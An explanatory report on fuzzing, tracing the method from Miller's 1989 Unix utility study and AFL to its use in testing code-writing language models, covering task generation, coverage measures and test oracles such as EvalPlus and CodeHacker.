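# Fuzzing language models with coding tasks, and what counts of unique failures show

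## What is fuzzing, and what would it mean to fuzz a language model?

Fuzzing is an automated way of testing software. A tool called a fuzzer generates many varied inputs, runs a program on each, and records the inputs that make it fail. Testers then group these inputs by the underlying fault and count the groups to get the number of unique bugs. The method dates from the late 1980s and is now routine in software security. Godefroid (2020) reports in *Fuzzing*, a review of the field, that Microsoft requires it at every product interface that takes untrusted input.

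Like a program, a language model that writes code takes inputs and sometimes fails on them. A tester could generate thousands of coding tasks, record the failures, group them and count the groups. Robustness is the degree to which the model stays correct when its tasks or conditions vary. What the tester could conclude about it depends on how much of the method for fuzzing programs still applies to models.

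### Random characters and Unix utilities

Fuzzing is named after a program that Miller, Fredriksen and So describe in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989, published in a journal in 1990). One of them had logged in to his workstation from home over a telephone line during a storm. Noise on the line added stray characters to what he typed, and these crashed ordinary Unix programs. A utility may reject nonsense with an error message, but it should not crash, so the researchers set out to send nonsense to as many utilities as they could.

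Their program `fuzz` wrote streams of random characters, up to 100,000 at a time. A second program passed the stream to utilities that read input from a terminal, such as text editors. A script ran each utility and then checked for a core file, the copy of a program's memory that Unix saves after a crash. The utility could crash, hang (loop without end) or finish normally. Finishing normally counted as success whatever the output was, so nobody had to work out the correct output for random input.

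The study covered 88 utilities and seven versions of Unix, one of which ran only a single utility. On each of the other six, between 24 and 33 per cent of the utilities crashed or hung, including the popular editors `vi` and `emacs`. IBM's AIX was about as vulnerable as the rest, although it had gone through commercial product testing. Miller and colleagues debugged the failures and traced many to a few familiar programming mistakes, such as writing past the end of an array. They said they could not estimate how many bugs remained in any given program.

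Such a crude signal lets testers compare the results of classic fuzzing across applications, operating systems and vendors, according to Miller's fuzzing page at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In the follow-up study *Fuzz Revisited*, Miller, Koski and colleagues found that every system they compared between 1990 and 1995 had become noticeably more reliable, though failure rates remained significant. The main measure in 1990 was the share of utilities that failed, not the number of distinct bugs.

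### The parts of a fuzzer

Modern fuzzers are more elaborate, but most have the same parts. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes them as a loop: choose a configuration, generate inputs, run the program and check the result, update the configuration, and decide whether to continue. Running this loop on one system under test with a fixed budget is called a campaign.

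The generator can write inputs from nothing, as `fuzz` did, or mutate seeds, which are well-formed sample inputs. Godefroid gives a working example of mutation in about ten lines of code. It takes a valid file, overwrites a few randomly chosen bytes with random values, runs the application on the result and reports a bug if the application crashes. It changes at most about one byte in every thousand, so that the file stays nearly valid. A program that reads images will reject pure garbage at its first check, so garbage exercises very little of its code, whereas a nearly valid image reaches code deeper in the program before anything fails. For strict formats such as XML, even light mutation tends to break the structure, so testers may instead write a grammar from which the fuzzer builds valid inputs. Writing the grammar takes skill and labour, and the fuzzer's effectiveness depends on the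 grammar's quality.

The oracle is the check that determines whether a run has failed. The simplest oracle checks for a crash, and testers often add a runtime checker such as AddressSanitizer, which also reports memory errors that would not cause a crash. An input that fails the check is a failing case. In triage, the last step, testers replay each failing case, reduce it to the part that triggers the failure, and look for the cause. They deduplicate the cases by grouping those they judge to share a cause, and each group counts as one unique failure.

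### Black-box, coverage-guided and white-box fuzzing

Fuzzers differ in how much of a program they can observe. *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* illustrates the difference with a small program that reads four characters, compares them with `b`, `a`, `d` and `!` in turn, and aborts if at least three match.

A black-box fuzzer has access only to the program's inputs and outputs. If it draws four random bytes at a time, each try has about one chance in 4.2 million of causing the abort, and a near miss looks the same as any other harmless run.

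A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input reaches. The best-known one is American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, released in 2013 and now continued by a community project, AFL++. AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach* and its companion *Technical "whitepaper" for afl-fuzz* set out the procedure:

1. A special compiler inserts a few instructions at each branch of the program. Every run then leaves a record of the jumps it made from one piece of code to the next, and roughly how often it made each.
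2. AFL loads the seeds into a queue.
3. It takes the next file from the queue and trims it to the smallest size that leaves the program's recorded behaviour unchanged.
4. It mutates the file repeatedly. It flips bits, adds small integers and inserts values that often cause trouble, such as the largest integer a variable can hold. Later it stacks random edits on top of one another and splices files together.
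5. It runs the program on every mutant. A mutant that produces a new jump joins the queue, and so does one that moves the count for a known jump into a new band. (The bands are 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15 and so on, so a loop that runs 48 times instead of 47 earns nothing.) AFL saves mutants that crash or hang the program in separate folders.
6. It goes back to step 3.

The queue lets the search build on partial success. In the four-letter program, the first input with a correct letter takes a branch that no earlier input took, so AFL keeps it and mutates it further. The guidance is limited even here, because AFL discards any input that makes no new jump, including one whose overall route is new. Once earlier inputs have matched each letter separately, an input that matches two at once makes no new jump, so AFL discards it.

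AFL's developer tested how much the feedback helps on GNU `patch`, a program that applies lists of edits to files, with a dummy text file as the only seed. Blind fuzzing with a comparable number of runs reached 265 distinct jumps and produced the first four bytes of a valid edit list. The full AFL method reached 2,597 jumps, nearly ten times as many, and produced a list with four edits. This was the developer's own experiment on a single program.

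White-box fuzzing computes new inputs from a program's branch conditions instead of relying on chance. The fuzzer runs the program on a valid input and records the condition at each branch as a formula. It then negates the conditions one at a time and passes the results to a constraint solver, which computes inputs that take the other branches. In *SAGE*, an account of Microsoft's white-box fuzzer, Godefroid, Levin and Molnar trace a close variant of the four-letter program from the input `good`. The first run yields four conditions, one per letter, and four new inputs. Repeating the process eventually covers every path. SAGE found roughly a third of the bugs that file fuzzing uncovered during the development of Windows 7, and because it usually ran last, the other methods had missed them. White-box fuzzing requires heavy computation, and one symbolic run of Excel involved nearly a billion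 machine instructions. Godefroid and colleagues recommend using both black-box and white-box fuzzing.

### A crashing input is not a bug

Miller and colleagues found this loop, shortened to its essentials, in `cb`, a utility that tidies the layout of C code:

```c
while ((cc = getch()) != c) {
    string[j++] = cc;
}
```

The loop copies characters into the array `string` until it reaches the closing character `c`, but never checks whether the array is full. Any input with too many characters before the closing one makes the loop write past the end of the array, and there are infinitely many such inputs. A fuzzer might record ten thousand of these failures, but they count as one bug because a single added check on `j` would fix them all.

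One bug can also produce several symptoms. In the Unix command shell `csh`, the string `!o%8f` crashed one version, while `!o%888888888f` made most versions hang. In both cases, the shell put the user's text into an error message and passed it to `printf`, a routine that treats a percent sign as a formatting instruction. A tally by symptom would list the crash and the hang separately, but replacing `printf` with a routine that simply prints text fixes both. The fuzzer had found only the first string; the researchers wrote the second by hand once they understood the fault.

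In ordinary software, a unique bug is roughly whatever a single repair would fix. Debugging every failing case is slow, so fuzzers use automatic rules to estimate which cases share a bug. These rules may count a bug more than once if the program can reach it by several routes.

### From programs to models

Each part of a fuzzer has a counterpart when we test a coding agent or a model that writes code. A coding agent is a model with tools to read and edit files and run commands over many steps.

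| Part | Ordinary program | Model or coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A file or a stream of characters | A coding task, with any files it needs |
| Generator | Random bytes, mutation or a grammar | A task generator that fills templates, alters existing tasks or asks a model for new ones |
| Seeds | Well-formed sample files | Existing tasks with known solutions |
| Output | The program's behaviour | The code, or the agent's actions |
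| Oracle | A crash, a hang or a checker's report | Usually a test suite; sometimes a reference solution or a human reviewer |
| Triage | Debugging to the faulty line | Grouping failures by presumed cause |

The table has no row for coverage because a standard language model performs much the same arithmetic whatever the prompt, so recording which branches its software takes would hardly distinguish one task from another. Fuzzing a model is therefore black-box fuzzing, unless the tester finds another signal of progress.

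The meaning of "unexpected input" also changes for a language model. Manès and colleagues define fuzzing as running a program on inputs from a space that extends beyond what the program expects. Random characters sent to an editor fit this definition, but a clear request to sort a list in an unusual order does not, because the model is meant to write code on request. Under this strict definition, many campaigns of generated tasks would count as random testing, and the looser, original sense of "fuzz" fits them better.

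The mapping is weakest at three points, the first of which is repetition. A program normally does the same thing each time it receives the same input. AFL++ reports a stability score, which is 100 per cent for most programs, to warn testers when a program behaves inconsistently. Language models usually pick each word with some randomness. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial model services still give varying answers at temperature 0, the setting at which the model always picks the most probable next token. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) traces most of the variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the server adds numbers, so rounding makes the sums differ slightly. Engineers can remove this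 effect with software that keeps the order fixed, so a tester who controls the server can make a failing case repeatable, but a repeatable failure may not be typical of the model.

Agents add to the variation because an early difference can change all the later steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) studied 60,000 agent runs. According to the summary in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and noticeable variation remained at temperature 0.

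A model's failure rate can hold steady while most of the tasks it fails change from one pass to the next. Suppose a model fails each of 1,000 tasks with probability 0.1, independently on every attempt. Two passes would each produce about 100 failures, but only about ten tasks would fail both times. Real tasks are less uniform, and a model will fail some of them every time, but one attempt per task isn't enough to distinguish those from tasks it fails only sometimes. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), which compares C++ code written by models and by people, raises the same doubt about whether a security flaw is typical of the model or appears only in one sample of its output. To address this, it uses three independent solutions per model for every task.

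A second difficulty is that wrong answers seldom cause a crash. A model can write a program that runs to the end but computes the wrong result, which the 1990 study would have recorded as a success. Failures therefore have to be detected with tests, written separately for each generated task. These tests may be too weak to catch bad code, or they may be mistaken and reject good code. The tester then loses an advantage that Godefroid credits to ordinary fuzzing, the absence of false alarms.

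Finally, a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights that training adjusted together, so no line of source code contains the fault. One repair removed both `csh` failures, which proved that they were the same bug. Further training might fix two of a model's failures at once, but it would also change a great deal else, so a shared fix is poor evidence of a shared cause. Any grouping of a model's failures therefore depends on a judgement about what they have in common, and a different judgement can give a different count from the same failing cases.

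### Three activities with similar names

Research that joins fuzzing to language models falls into three kinds of work, and a "unique failure" belongs to something different in each.

In one, the tester gives generated tasks to a model or coding agent and records where it fails. The failures belong to the model, or to the model and its tools together. All the strains above apply.

In another, the tester fuzzes programs that a model has written. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, had AI agents write new versions of ten Linux utilities from their documentation, then fuzzed these and the human-written originals with random input and with AFL++. The older method works as designed here, with a crash or a hang again serving as the oracle. Shafique and colleagues traced every failure to a bug at a specific line before counting it,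 which left 24 unique failures across both sets. But those failures belong to particular programs, which were produced by a long process of prompts, audits and human decisions as well as by a model.

The remaining kind uses a model as part of the fuzzer. In *FunFuzz* (Rodríguez Béjar, Romera Paredes and Hernández-Ramos, 2026), a model writes source programs to try to crash GCC and Clang, two widely used compilers. Models can also write the generators and the connecting code that a conventional fuzzer needs. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) surveys such systems, and *Fuzzing with Agents?* (2026) notes that open-source projects have adopted connecting code from one of them. The unique failures that *FunFuzz* reports are faults in the compilers, so a high count reflects well on the model. Only the first two activities, testing models on generated tasks and fuzzing the programs they write,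 are relevant to how reliably a model writes code, so the report covers only those from here on. "Fuzzing" can also mean automated searches for prompts that defeat a model's refusals, or adding noise to a model's internals.

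## How are coding tasks generated to make a model fail?

Every generated coding task needs tests of its own. Testers can fill in a template whose tests contain the same blanks, reword an existing task and keep its tests, or have a language model write a new task along with its tests. One small task will illustrate each method:

> Write a Python function that takes a list of integers, adds up the even ones from index 1 to index 8 (including both ends), and returns 0 if there are none.

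Python numbers the items of a list from 0, so index 1 is the second item. A correct answer needs only one line of working code:

```python
def sum_even(lst):
    return sum(x for x in lst[1:9] if x % 2 == 0)
```

The slice `lst[1:9]` stops just before index 9. A model that writes `lst[1:8]` leaves out the last number.

### Templates and task neighbourhoods

Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson, in *The "Question Neighbourhood" Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, present Turbulence, a benchmark that contains this task as a template. The template has parameters p1 and p2 in place of the numbers 1 and 8, and a rule that p2 may not be smaller than p1. Each permitted pair of values gives one task, called an instance, and all the instances together form the task neighbourhood. In symbols, for a template T with parameters p1 to pn and a rule C:

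N(T) = { T(v1, …, vn) : each vi is an allowed value of pi, and C(v1, …, vn) holds }

Neighbours share their wording but not their solutions. The code above is wrong for indices 2 to 8.

Turbulence has 60 templates, which the researchers wrote from scratch so that models could not recall answers from their training data. They chose 100 sets of values for each template, which gives 6,000 tasks. They picked some values by hand to cover awkward cases and drew the rest at random, mostly from numbers of one to three digits.

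The tests have the same blanks as the tasks. One test for the even-sum template builds a long list of odd numbers that runs past index p2, and expects the answer 0. Each model's code must parse, define a function with the right name and number of arguments, and pass the fixed tests. It is also fuzzed in the ordinary way, by checking that it agrees with a reference solution, filled in with the same values, on a series of random lists.

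A mistake in a template spreads to all its instances, so one bad test could produce a hundred false failures. Honarvar and colleagues had two experienced Python programmers solve an instance of every template and investigated each disagreement between the programmers' code and the tests. As a result, they reworded 10 templates and corrected 10 oracles.

Because a model's output varies, it answers each instance several times. Suppose it gives R answers to each of M instances, and let o(i, j) be 1 if answer j to instance i passes and 0 if it fails. Turbulence computes three scores for each neighbourhood:

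- Accuracy is the share of all answers that pass, or Σ o(i, j) / (M × R).
- Correctness potential is the share of instances with at least one passing answer.
- Consistent correctness is the share of instances for which all R answers pass.

If a model answers 100 instances five times each, and always solves 90 of them, solves 6 three times out of five, and never solves the other 4, its accuracy is (450 + 18) / 500 = 0.936. Its correctness potential is 0.96 and its consistent correctness is 0.90. Accuracy alone would not show that the model failed four instances every time.

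Honarvar and colleagues tested 22 models and collected 1.32 million answers, with five per instance both at each model's default temperature and at temperature 0. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are now of historical interest. The best models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a median accuracy above 0.95 across the 60 neighbourhoods, but each had between 9 and 14 neighbourhoods where its accuracy was far below its usual level. The weakest model, Cohere's Command, failed about 94 per cent of the time.

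The results for GPT-4o illustrate what repeated answers add:

| GPT-4o's result in a neighbourhood | Default temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer correct | 13 | 26 |
| Every task solved at least once, but not always | 26 | 10 |
| Some tasks solved, at least one never solved | 19 | 21 |
| No correct answers | 2 | 3 |

Lowering the temperature removed many of the occasional slips and doubled the number of perfect neighbourhoods, but it did not reduce the number of neighbourhoods where the model solved some tasks and failed another on all five attempts. Honarvar and colleagues call this pattern inconsistent generalisation, and the method is mainly intended to find it. For example, Llama 3.1 405B was asked to count the parts of a grid that contain exactly p numbers. It wrote five different correct programs when p was 107 and five incorrect ones when p was 111. At least one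 of the incorrect programs counted only the non-zero entries.

Some of these gaps may be due to chance. Suppose a model has a 0.4 probability of failing any task in a neighbourhood, independently on each attempt. It will fail a given task five times in a row with probability 0.4⁵, or about 0.01. In a neighbourhood of 100 tasks, there is then a 64 per cent chance that at least one task looks impossible for the model, although all are equally hard for it. More attempts at the tasks it failed every time would show whether those failures were due to chance.

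Failures that follow a pattern are better evidence. Models often went wrong when a range began at 0, or when its ends were equal or differed by 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to return the positive numbers from index 0 to index 1 of a list. Its code treated the two numbers stored there as the limits of a range, so for the list [4, 6, 8] it returned [4, 5, 6] instead of [4, 6]. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had to add up a number's divisors between 3 and 4 inclusive, and wrote a function that always returns 0. A tester could look for the same weakness in the even-sum task by setting both indices to 5.

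Honarvar and colleagues argue that neighbouring tasks should be equally difficult, so uneven results point to limits in a model's reasoning. This is plausible for the even-sum task but not for every template. In another template, the task is to count the subsets of size p in a given set. With p = 90, GPT-4o wrote code that builds every such subset in memory and counts them, which is unworkable for a large set. The same method works for small subsets, so the model may have written equally poor code for the neighbouring tasks it passed, and passed them only because p was smaller.

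### Rewriting an existing task

A tester who already has a task with reliable tests can reword the task and reuse the tests, because every correct program remains correct if the meaning stays the same. Honarvar and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which small changes, such as renaming variables or rephrasing the prompt, affected the code that models produced.

Rewording a prompt can accidentally change the task. "Add up the even numbers in positions 1 to 8" is an ambiguous rewording of the example task, because many people count positions from 1 and would start with the first item instead of the second. A model that reads it that way would fail the old tests with a reasonable answer. By a strict standard, which this rewording does not meet, two prompts set the same task only if exactly the same programs satisfy both.

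Longer rewrites carry more risk. Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, took 100 problems in the style of the interview-practice site LeetCode and had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrite each in seven ways. Applied to the even-sum task, their main methods would produce something like this:

| Rewrite | Illustration with the even-sum task | Preservation score |
|---|---|---|
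| Storytelling | A beekeeper numbers her hives from 0 and adds up the even jar counts from hive 1 to hive 8 | 8.89 |
| Gamification | A robot earns points for the even numbers on tiles 1 to 8 | 8.01 |
| Domain shift | The list becomes a series of daily revenues | 7.07 |
| Example perturbation | The worked examples change | 6.71 |
| Distracting constraints | The prompt adds that the list reads the same backwards | 3.82 |

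The preservation score is a rating from 1 to 10 of how well the rewrites kept the original logic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also one of the models tested, gave the ratings. The two remaining methods fully or partly reversed the problem's goal and scored 1.83 and 2.56.

The low score suggests that the distracting constraints are not logically inert, although Roh and colleagues describe them that way. For example, adding that the list reads the same backwards makes it correct to take items 1 to 8 from the end of the list instead of the beginning. A program that does this will fail the original tests, which use ordinary lists. Added constraints can also help. In 11 cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved the "distracting" version after failing the original, perhaps because the addition specified something that the original had left out.

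The reversed problems were more plainly flawed because their tests still checked for the original goal. Several models correctly solved a reversed problem about counting older passengers but failed the tests, while Qwen2.5-Coder ignored the reversal and passed. Gemini 2.5 Flash's drop from 95.0 to 42.6 per cent on these problems is therefore weak evidence of the model's ability.

For the other rewrites, the paper gives two sets of results that do not agree. One is a summary for each model and the other a breakdown into easy, medium and hard problems. Adding up the breakdown (33 easy problems, 50 medium and 17 hard) gives much lower scores:

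| Model | Original problems (% solved) | Storytelling: summary | Storytelling: from breakdown | Distraction: summary | Distraction: from breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 97.4 | 94 | 95.5 | 90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90 | 63.4 | 41 | 47.9 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-14B | 88 | 91.2 | 81 | 83.8 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 59 | 79.7 | 61 | 65.0 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 44.7 | 22 | 37.6 | 17 |

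A score of 95.5 per cent cannot come from 100 problems that a model either passes or fails. The summary scores may be based on individual test cases instead of whole problems, in which case they are not comparable with the first column. In the summary, distracting constraints raised the scores of six of the nine models, but in the breakdown they lowered all nine, by between 2 and 64 percentage points. The paper's claim that some rewrites improve accuracy by as much as 35.3 points is equally doubtful, since the same gain is 12 points in the breakdown.

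In both sets of figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did far worse on rewritten problems, and storytelling lowered its score more than any other model's. On easy problems with a story added, its score fell from 100 to 48.5 per cent, while the much weaker DeepSeek-7B's rose from 90.9 to 97.0. Roh and colleagues link Claude's decline to a lack of explanatory comments in its code. A drop this large in a single strong model could also come from how the experiment prompted it or extracted its answers.

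The rewriting model is another possible source of error. In one problem, the task is to read a passenger's age from two particular characters in a string. Claude read the right characters in the original version but started one position too late in the game version. This is Claude's mistake only if the rewrite gave the positions correctly, and the model that wrote it solved only 19 per cent of the original problems.

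Even a faithful rewrite tests more than the original, because the model has to find the same programming task inside a story about hives. A failure still counts against the model's robustness, since a robust model should cope with odd wording. How much the failure matters depends on whether people would plausibly write such a prompt. People fairly often write rambling requests with irrelevant details, but they rarely ask about robots that score points on tiles.

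### Models as problem setters

Templates and rewrites produce tasks close to those people have written. To get tasks less like these, a tester can have a language model invent them, but the model must then also supply the tests, and it may get either the task or the tests wrong. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to deal with this problem for programming contests.

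AutoCode starts from a seed, a problem from the contest site Codeforces. A model adds, removes or changes some of its conditions to make a new problem. For example, it might turn the even-sum task into one that gives a list of up to 200,000 numbers and a long series of commands, each of which either changes one number or requests the sum of the even numbers between two indices. The model also writes two solutions, an efficient one and a slow but simple one. In the example, the simple solution would loop through the list at each request, while the efficient one would store partial sums.

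Next, the system prepares the tests with the help of three programs:

1. A validator rejects inputs that break the rules of the problem, such as an index beyond the end of the list. The model writes 10 legal inputs and 30 that are only just illegal, then three candidate validators. AutoCode keeps the candidate that classifies the most inputs correctly.
2. A generator produces the inputs. It goes through all very small cases, adds random and extreme ones, and builds large cases designed to make inefficient programs run out of time. The validator then removes any illegal inputs.
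3. A checker compares a program's output with the reference answer. This can be difficult if a problem has several right answers. AutoCode again picks the best of three candidates, this time with 40 sample outputs and their expected verdicts.

Finally, AutoCode runs both solutions on all the tests and accepts the problem only if their answers agree wherever the slow solution finishes in time. This step discards 27 per cent of the problems and raises the share with a correct reference solution, as judged by human experts, from 86 to 94 per cent. The other 6 per cent of accepted problems still have a wrong solution as their answer key. When the same model wrote both solutions, their agreement is weak evidence that they are correct, because the model may have misread the problem in the same way each time.

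Zhou and colleagues measured the quality of the tests separately, on existing problems that have official verdicts. On 7,538 problems with about 196,000 human submissions, tests written with OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the official verdict 91.1 per cent of the time, compared with 81.0 per cent for the best earlier method. On 720 recent Codeforces problems, with GPT-5 writing the tests and language models writing the submissions, agreement was 98.7 per cent. The problems, the submissions and the model all differed between the two evaluations, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them.

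The tests rejected 14.1 per cent of correct programs in the larger experiment and 1.2 per cent in the smaller one. This rate is the most important number for someone looking for failures. If a model wrote correct programs for 90 tasks out of 100, the higher rate would produce about 13 false failures alongside fewer than 10 real ones, while the lower rate would produce only about one false failure. A stronger model writes more correct programs, so a larger share of its apparent failures comes from faulty tests.

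AutoCode's problems were usually correct but seldom very original. Expert contest programmers found a novel or creative design in 23 per cent of them and considered 3.2 per cent good enough for the top international contests. The models tended to combine known techniques and require complicated implementations, whereas human setters value problems that require a new insight. The models also rated their own problems unreliably. The correlation between o3's ratings and the experts' was 0.07 for quality and 0.11 for novelty, although the experts agreed well with one another on quality (0.71). These findings apply to 2025 models, and later ones may be more inventive.

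A tester may not need elegant problems, since a clumsy combination of familiar ideas can still expose a weakness. AutoCode's filter is a greater concern, because it discards any problem that it cannot confirm with a correct reference solution. About 4.2 per cent of the generated problems were sound but too hard for the model that wrote them, so AutoCode discarded them. If the tester is examining that same model, these are the tasks that would make it fail.

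### Steering the search

These methods can all produce more tasks than it is practical to run, and a good model will solve most of them. AFL uses code coverage to pick out promising inputs, but coverage cannot pick out promising coding tasks for a model, so researchers have tried to use neurons, the units in a neural network that each compute a number from the input.

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output passes a threshold for at least one test input. It found that neuron coverage varied much more with the network and the inputs than did line coverage of the Python code that trains and runs the network. A standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of the neurons in three networks. As *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains, DeepXplore's search ran several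 networks on the same inputs and tried to increase both the disagreements between them and their neuron coverage. *TensorFuzz* (2018) then applied coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks and tentatively claimed to be the first to do so.

This approach assumes that inputs which activate new neurons are more likely to reveal faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) questioned this, arguing that the early successes probably came from the search for adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to cause errors, and had little to do with coverage. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), by Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, tested the assumption on a larger scale. It raised coverage by adding a term that favoured more diverse network activity to existing attack algorithms. As coverage rose, the test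 suites found fewer defects, their inputs looked less natural, and the networks' predictions leaned more heavily towards particular answers.

Most of this research concerned networks that classify images. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) extended it to language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models classified, translated or summarised text, and none of the tasks involved writing code. For each classifier, the researchers took 5,000 inputs that it handled correctly and made two altered copies of each, one with a harmless change, such as a typing error, and one with a change that made the model give a wrong answer. In one case, misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed a model's answer on whether two questions meant the same thing.

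The two sets of copies differed in neuron coverage by only 0.32 per cent on average. If coverage were a sign of errors, the second set should have raised it much more than the first. One coverage measure, which records how many neurons go outside the range seen in training, rose in GPT-type models by 0.221 with the inputs that caused errors and by 0.216 with the harmless ones. Almost any new input raises coverage, whether or not the model gets it wrong. Using coverage to guide the search still produced slightly more adversarial inputs, by 4.56 per cent according to the paper's abstract and 3.35 per cent according to its introduction.

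Newer coverage measures also have problems. One of them, NLC, is based on how the outputs of neurons vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC lacks two basic properties of a coverage measure, because it can go down when a tester adds an input and can depend on the order of the inputs. In the experiments by Ren and colleagues, every set of error-causing inputs they added lowered the NLC score, which supports the first objection.

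Neuron coverage may still help a tester avoid near-duplicates. Ren and colleagues found that it correctly reflected how widely a set of inputs was spread in 26 of 33 configurations. But measuring it requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell their models as a service do not provide. Comparing the task texts might achieve the same thing with fewer resources.

The alternative is to choose new tasks based on the model's answers, which are visible without access to its internals. The case for this approach rests mainly on argument. The simplest version is to keep each task the model fails and generate similar ones. If a model fails the even-sum task for indices 5 and 5, the tester would try 6 and 6, then 0 and 0, then a different template with equal indices. Failures that users report with coding agents could also serve as seeds.

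Near misses can also guide the search, as they did in the four-letter program. For a language model, the signal is its success rate on repeated attempts. A task that the model solves three times out of five is probably closer to a failure than one it always solves, so the tester could alter that task first. Around 5 per cent of AutoCode's problems had a success rate between 0.1 and 0.5, which would make them good starting points. The drawback is that the model must attempt every task several times before the success rate is informative.

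A search guided by past failures may also keep finding the same failure. It could produce hundreds of failing cases with equal indices, all due to one misunderstanding, and never use a template about strings. It also biases the tasks against the model whose failures guided the search, which makes comparisons with other models unfair.

Steering the search toward harder tasks avoids some of this repetition, because a harder task may be hard for a new reason. Zhou and colleagues found that problems experts judged novel were on average 498 rating points harder than their seeds, compared with 108 points for the rest. Experts' quality ratings also correlated with difficulty, at up to 0.60. However, the correlation fell to about 0.18 when a model estimated the difficulty, so an automatic search would have only a weak signal to follow. Harder tasks also change what the campaign measures, because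 failures on very hard problems show the limit of a model's ability. A search for ever harder tasks may miss failures of robustness, such as when a model solves the even-sum task for indices 1 to 8 but not for 5 to 5.

The closest equivalent of code coverage would be to keep tasks that make the model behave in a new way, but the tester has to decide what counts as new. Turbulence sorts failures into nine types, such as syntax errors, runtime errors and wrong results. These types are too coarse to guide a search, because on average about 92 per cent of the failures were programs that ran and gave a wrong result, which cover only two of the types. The pattern of passed and failed tests would be more informative. For example, one answer to the even-sum task might fail only when the indices are equal, and another only when the list contains negative numbers. Keeping one task for each new pattern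 would spread the search across different faults, if the tests are varied enough to separate them.

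## How does the tester know that the model has failed?

A fuzzer can detect a crash without any information about what the program is for, but to detect a wrong answer it needs the right answer, or at least some information about it. Software testers call this the oracle problem. It is harder to avoid with language models than with Unix utilities because most of the faulty code that models write runs without crashing, as in Turbulence.

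An oracle raises a false alarm when it rejects correct code, and it misses a failure when it accepts faulty code. In the even-sum task, a program with the faulty slice `lst[1:8]` gives the right answer for every list with fewer than nine items, and for longer lists when the number at index 8 is odd. Tests with three long lists of random integers would miss the mistake about one time in eight, while tests with three short lists would always miss it.

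### Test suites and reference solutions

HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks that OpenAI published in 2021, has an average of 9.6 tests per task. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, used fuzzing to find out how many wrong programs such a suite lets through. Their system, EvalPlus, works as follows:

1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution for a task and writes about 30 seed inputs that cover awkward cases.
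2. A mutator changes the seeds but keeps their data types. It adds 1 to an integer, repeats an item in a list or deletes part of a string, and so produces about 1,000 more inputs. For 83 of the tasks, the researchers also wrote conditions that a legal input must meet, such as n > 0, and EvalPlus discards inputs that break them.
3. EvalPlus runs the model's program and the reference solution on every input and compares the outputs. This is called differential testing, and any difference counts as a failure.

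The new suite averaged 764.1 tests per task, and GPT-4's score fell from 88.4 to 76.2 per cent. About 20 of the 145 programs that had passed were therefore wrong. In one task, the program had to return the items that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's code sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which does not keep the order, but the original tests did not expose this. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original suite overtook it on the new one.

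The choice of tests mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues cut the suite to about 16 tests per task, and GPT-4 still scored only 78.0 per cent. When they chose tests only to reach every branch of the reference solution, its score rose to 86.0. When they chose tests that other models' wrong programs had failed, it scored 78.7. Branch coverage is a poor guide here because a wrong program often goes wrong at a point where the correct one has no branch. In the even-sum task, a single short list can exercise all of the reference code without revealing the wrong slice.

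A reference solution can be wrong, which causes false alarms. Liu and colleagues found 18 defects in HumanEval's reference solutions, ten of them errors of logic. The solution to a date-checking task lacked a pair of brackets and so rejected the 31st of every month.

### Tests aimed at one program

EvalPlus generates its inputs without reading the program under test. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has an agent read the program first. The agent looks for a likely weakness, checks its guess with small trial inputs, and then builds an input to break the program. Given `lst[1:8]`, it could directly build a list of nine items that ends in an even number.

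Before it tries to break any program, the agent tests its own tools. It sends the validator illegal inputs that look legal and legal inputs that look suspicious. It sends the checker wrong outputs in the right format and correct outputs that differ from the reference. Whenever a tool gives the wrong verdict, the agent repairs it. Human experts had to step in for fewer than 5 per cent of cases.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 contest problems. For problems with one expected output, the share of wrong programs that the tests rejected rose from 85.7 to 96.3 per cent, while the share of correct programs they accepted stayed at about 96 per cent. The language models' scores fell by 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points. But even a targeted search misses many wrong programs. With the best model, the agent broke only 65 per cent of a set of programs already known to be wrong. The tester also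 has to run every new test on every model to keep comparisons fair.

A few wrong programs had been rejected only because they failed on illegal inputs, which they were not required to handle. On problems that need a custom checker, removing illegal inputs lowered the share of wrong programs rejected from 82.18 to 82.08 per cent. The effect on the score is tiny, but a tester who groups failures by cause would have recorded the wrong cause for those programs.

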